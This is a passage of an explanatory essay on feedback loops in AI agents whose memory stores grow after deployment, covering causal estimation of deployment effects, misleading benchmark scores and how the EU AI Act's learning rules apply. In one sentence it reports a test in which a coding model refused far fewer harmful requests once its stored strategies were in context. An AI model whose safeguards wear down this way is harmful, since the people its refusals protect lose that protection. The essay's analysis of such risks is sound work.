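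In one simulated example, about half of all cases end badly without a warning system. Once a system warns people of high-risk cases and they act on the warnings, the share falls to about 3%. The new data are accurate, but they make high-risk cases look safe because people acted on the warnings. A model retrained on these data stops warning about those cases, and the share returns to about half.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the deployment effect can't be determined from data gathered only while the system is on, because worlds that produce the same data with the system on can differ completely with it off. For example, if every purchase goes through an agent that uses the store, the log can't be used to tell whether the store prevented a hundred shortages or caused ten.

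The simplest solution is a randomized comparison, in which some orders go to an agent or a human buyer without access to the store. If that is too risky, the company can record what a person would have done before showing the system's advice. A doctor might write down a treatment, see the prediction, and then decide. Let $X$ be the known features of a case and $A$ the action. The expected outcome without the system is then

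$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \mathrm{do}(D=0)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, A, \mathrm{do}(D=1)] \;\big|\; X, \mathrm{do}(D=0)\big]$$

The company uses current data to estimate the results of each action in each kind of case, then averages those estimates, weighting each action by how often people would have taken it without the system.

Agents make this easier because a company can replay an order at any time in a fresh session without memory to see what the agent would have chosen. It can then use the outcomes of similar orders to estimate the result of that choice. The method still depends on two strong assumptions: the system affects the outcome only through the recorded action, and nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome. The current data must also include every action that the memoryless agent would take, so the method can't evaluate a choice of supplier that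 the company no longer uses.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Many companies will instead track an agent's score on a fixed set of tasks. The score depends on the model, the tools and the tasks as well as the store, so a rise or fall alone is weak evidence about the store. The invented figures below also include a run without memory, for comparison.

| Test | With memory | Without memory | Contribution of memory |
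|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| June, after a model upgrade | 76% | 80% | −4 points |
| June, with the old model and harder tasks | 62% | 48% | +14 points |

The upgrade raises the score even though the store is becoming harmful, and the harder tasks lower the score even though the store is becoming more useful. An average can also stay level while individual answers become fixed, as it did in the simulation of ten rounds of generated search results. If the test tasks resemble the ones in memory, even a large positive contribution doesn't prove that a store is healthy, because the agent may be repeating old solutions that would fail on new work.

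### What Article 15(4) requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which keeps the 2024 wording.

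The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market or in use by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

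Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), but most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that rates a manufacturer's suppliers probably isn't.

### Does a growing memory count as learning?

The Act does not settle whether a system "continues to learn" if its weights are fixed and only its store of text grows. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that such a system does not, because the software merely puts stored text into the model's context. It argues that a rule treating this as learning could force a company to recertify a system that "has not changed at all". The paper criticizes a framework from the New South Wales government in Australia that describes agents as learning continuously and using memory to improve.

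*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies the rules on learning to changes outside the model's weights. It presents credit agents that improve by changing the software around the model, and treats Article 43(4), which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn, as the most important provision for these agents.

The broader reading seems better. The Act regulates systems, and a store is part of the system even if it isn't part of the model. A store can also change how the system behaves. In Shao and colleagues' test, the same coding model refused far fewer harmful requests once it had its own stored strategies in its context. And Article 15(4) is aimed at outputs that return as inputs, which a store makes possible. The broader reading needs a limit, because few people would say that a search tool learns whenever someone files a document. One sensible limit would be to include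 only stores where the system records its own conclusions and later acts on them.

Official guidance has not resolved the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. When the Commission published the draft in May, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that more guidelines would follow. A new annex from the Digital Omnibus has one code for systems that "learn from their environment" and another for agentic AI, and it excludes agentic AI from the first code. That suggests the two categories could otherwise overlap, but the codes only specify which systems an assessment body may certify.

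Technical standards don't help yet either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

### What providers can do now

Beyond Article 15(4), the answer also affects whether a change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change legally creates a new system, which needs a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats learning after deployment as a possible substantial modification, unless the provider anticipated the adaptation. It warns that substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design" without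 a defined boundary around what may change while an agent runs.

A provider can therefore reduce its legal risk under either reading by describing in advance which records agents may write, what checks the records must pass and how far the records may change the agent's behavior. The planted change and the replay could then show whether the store stays within those limits.

Several other duties for high-risk systems don't depend on whether the system learns. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, make it as resilient as possible to errors, and enable it to log events automatically. A wrong record that agents keep retrieving is an error within the system, so the law would still cover it if the provider called the store "memory" instead of "learning". The logs could also supply some of the provenance that an audit needs, if providers design them to record what each agent retrieved.

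Checking for bias may also require sensitive data. A bank can't tell whether its agents' notes increasingly disadvantage an ethnic group without some information about ethnicity. The credit agents in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* had no mechanism for monitoring bias, and the test data included no protected characteristics. Article 4a, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers and deployers to process such data under strict conditions when they need it to detect or correct bias. For deployers, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't require them to check for bias.
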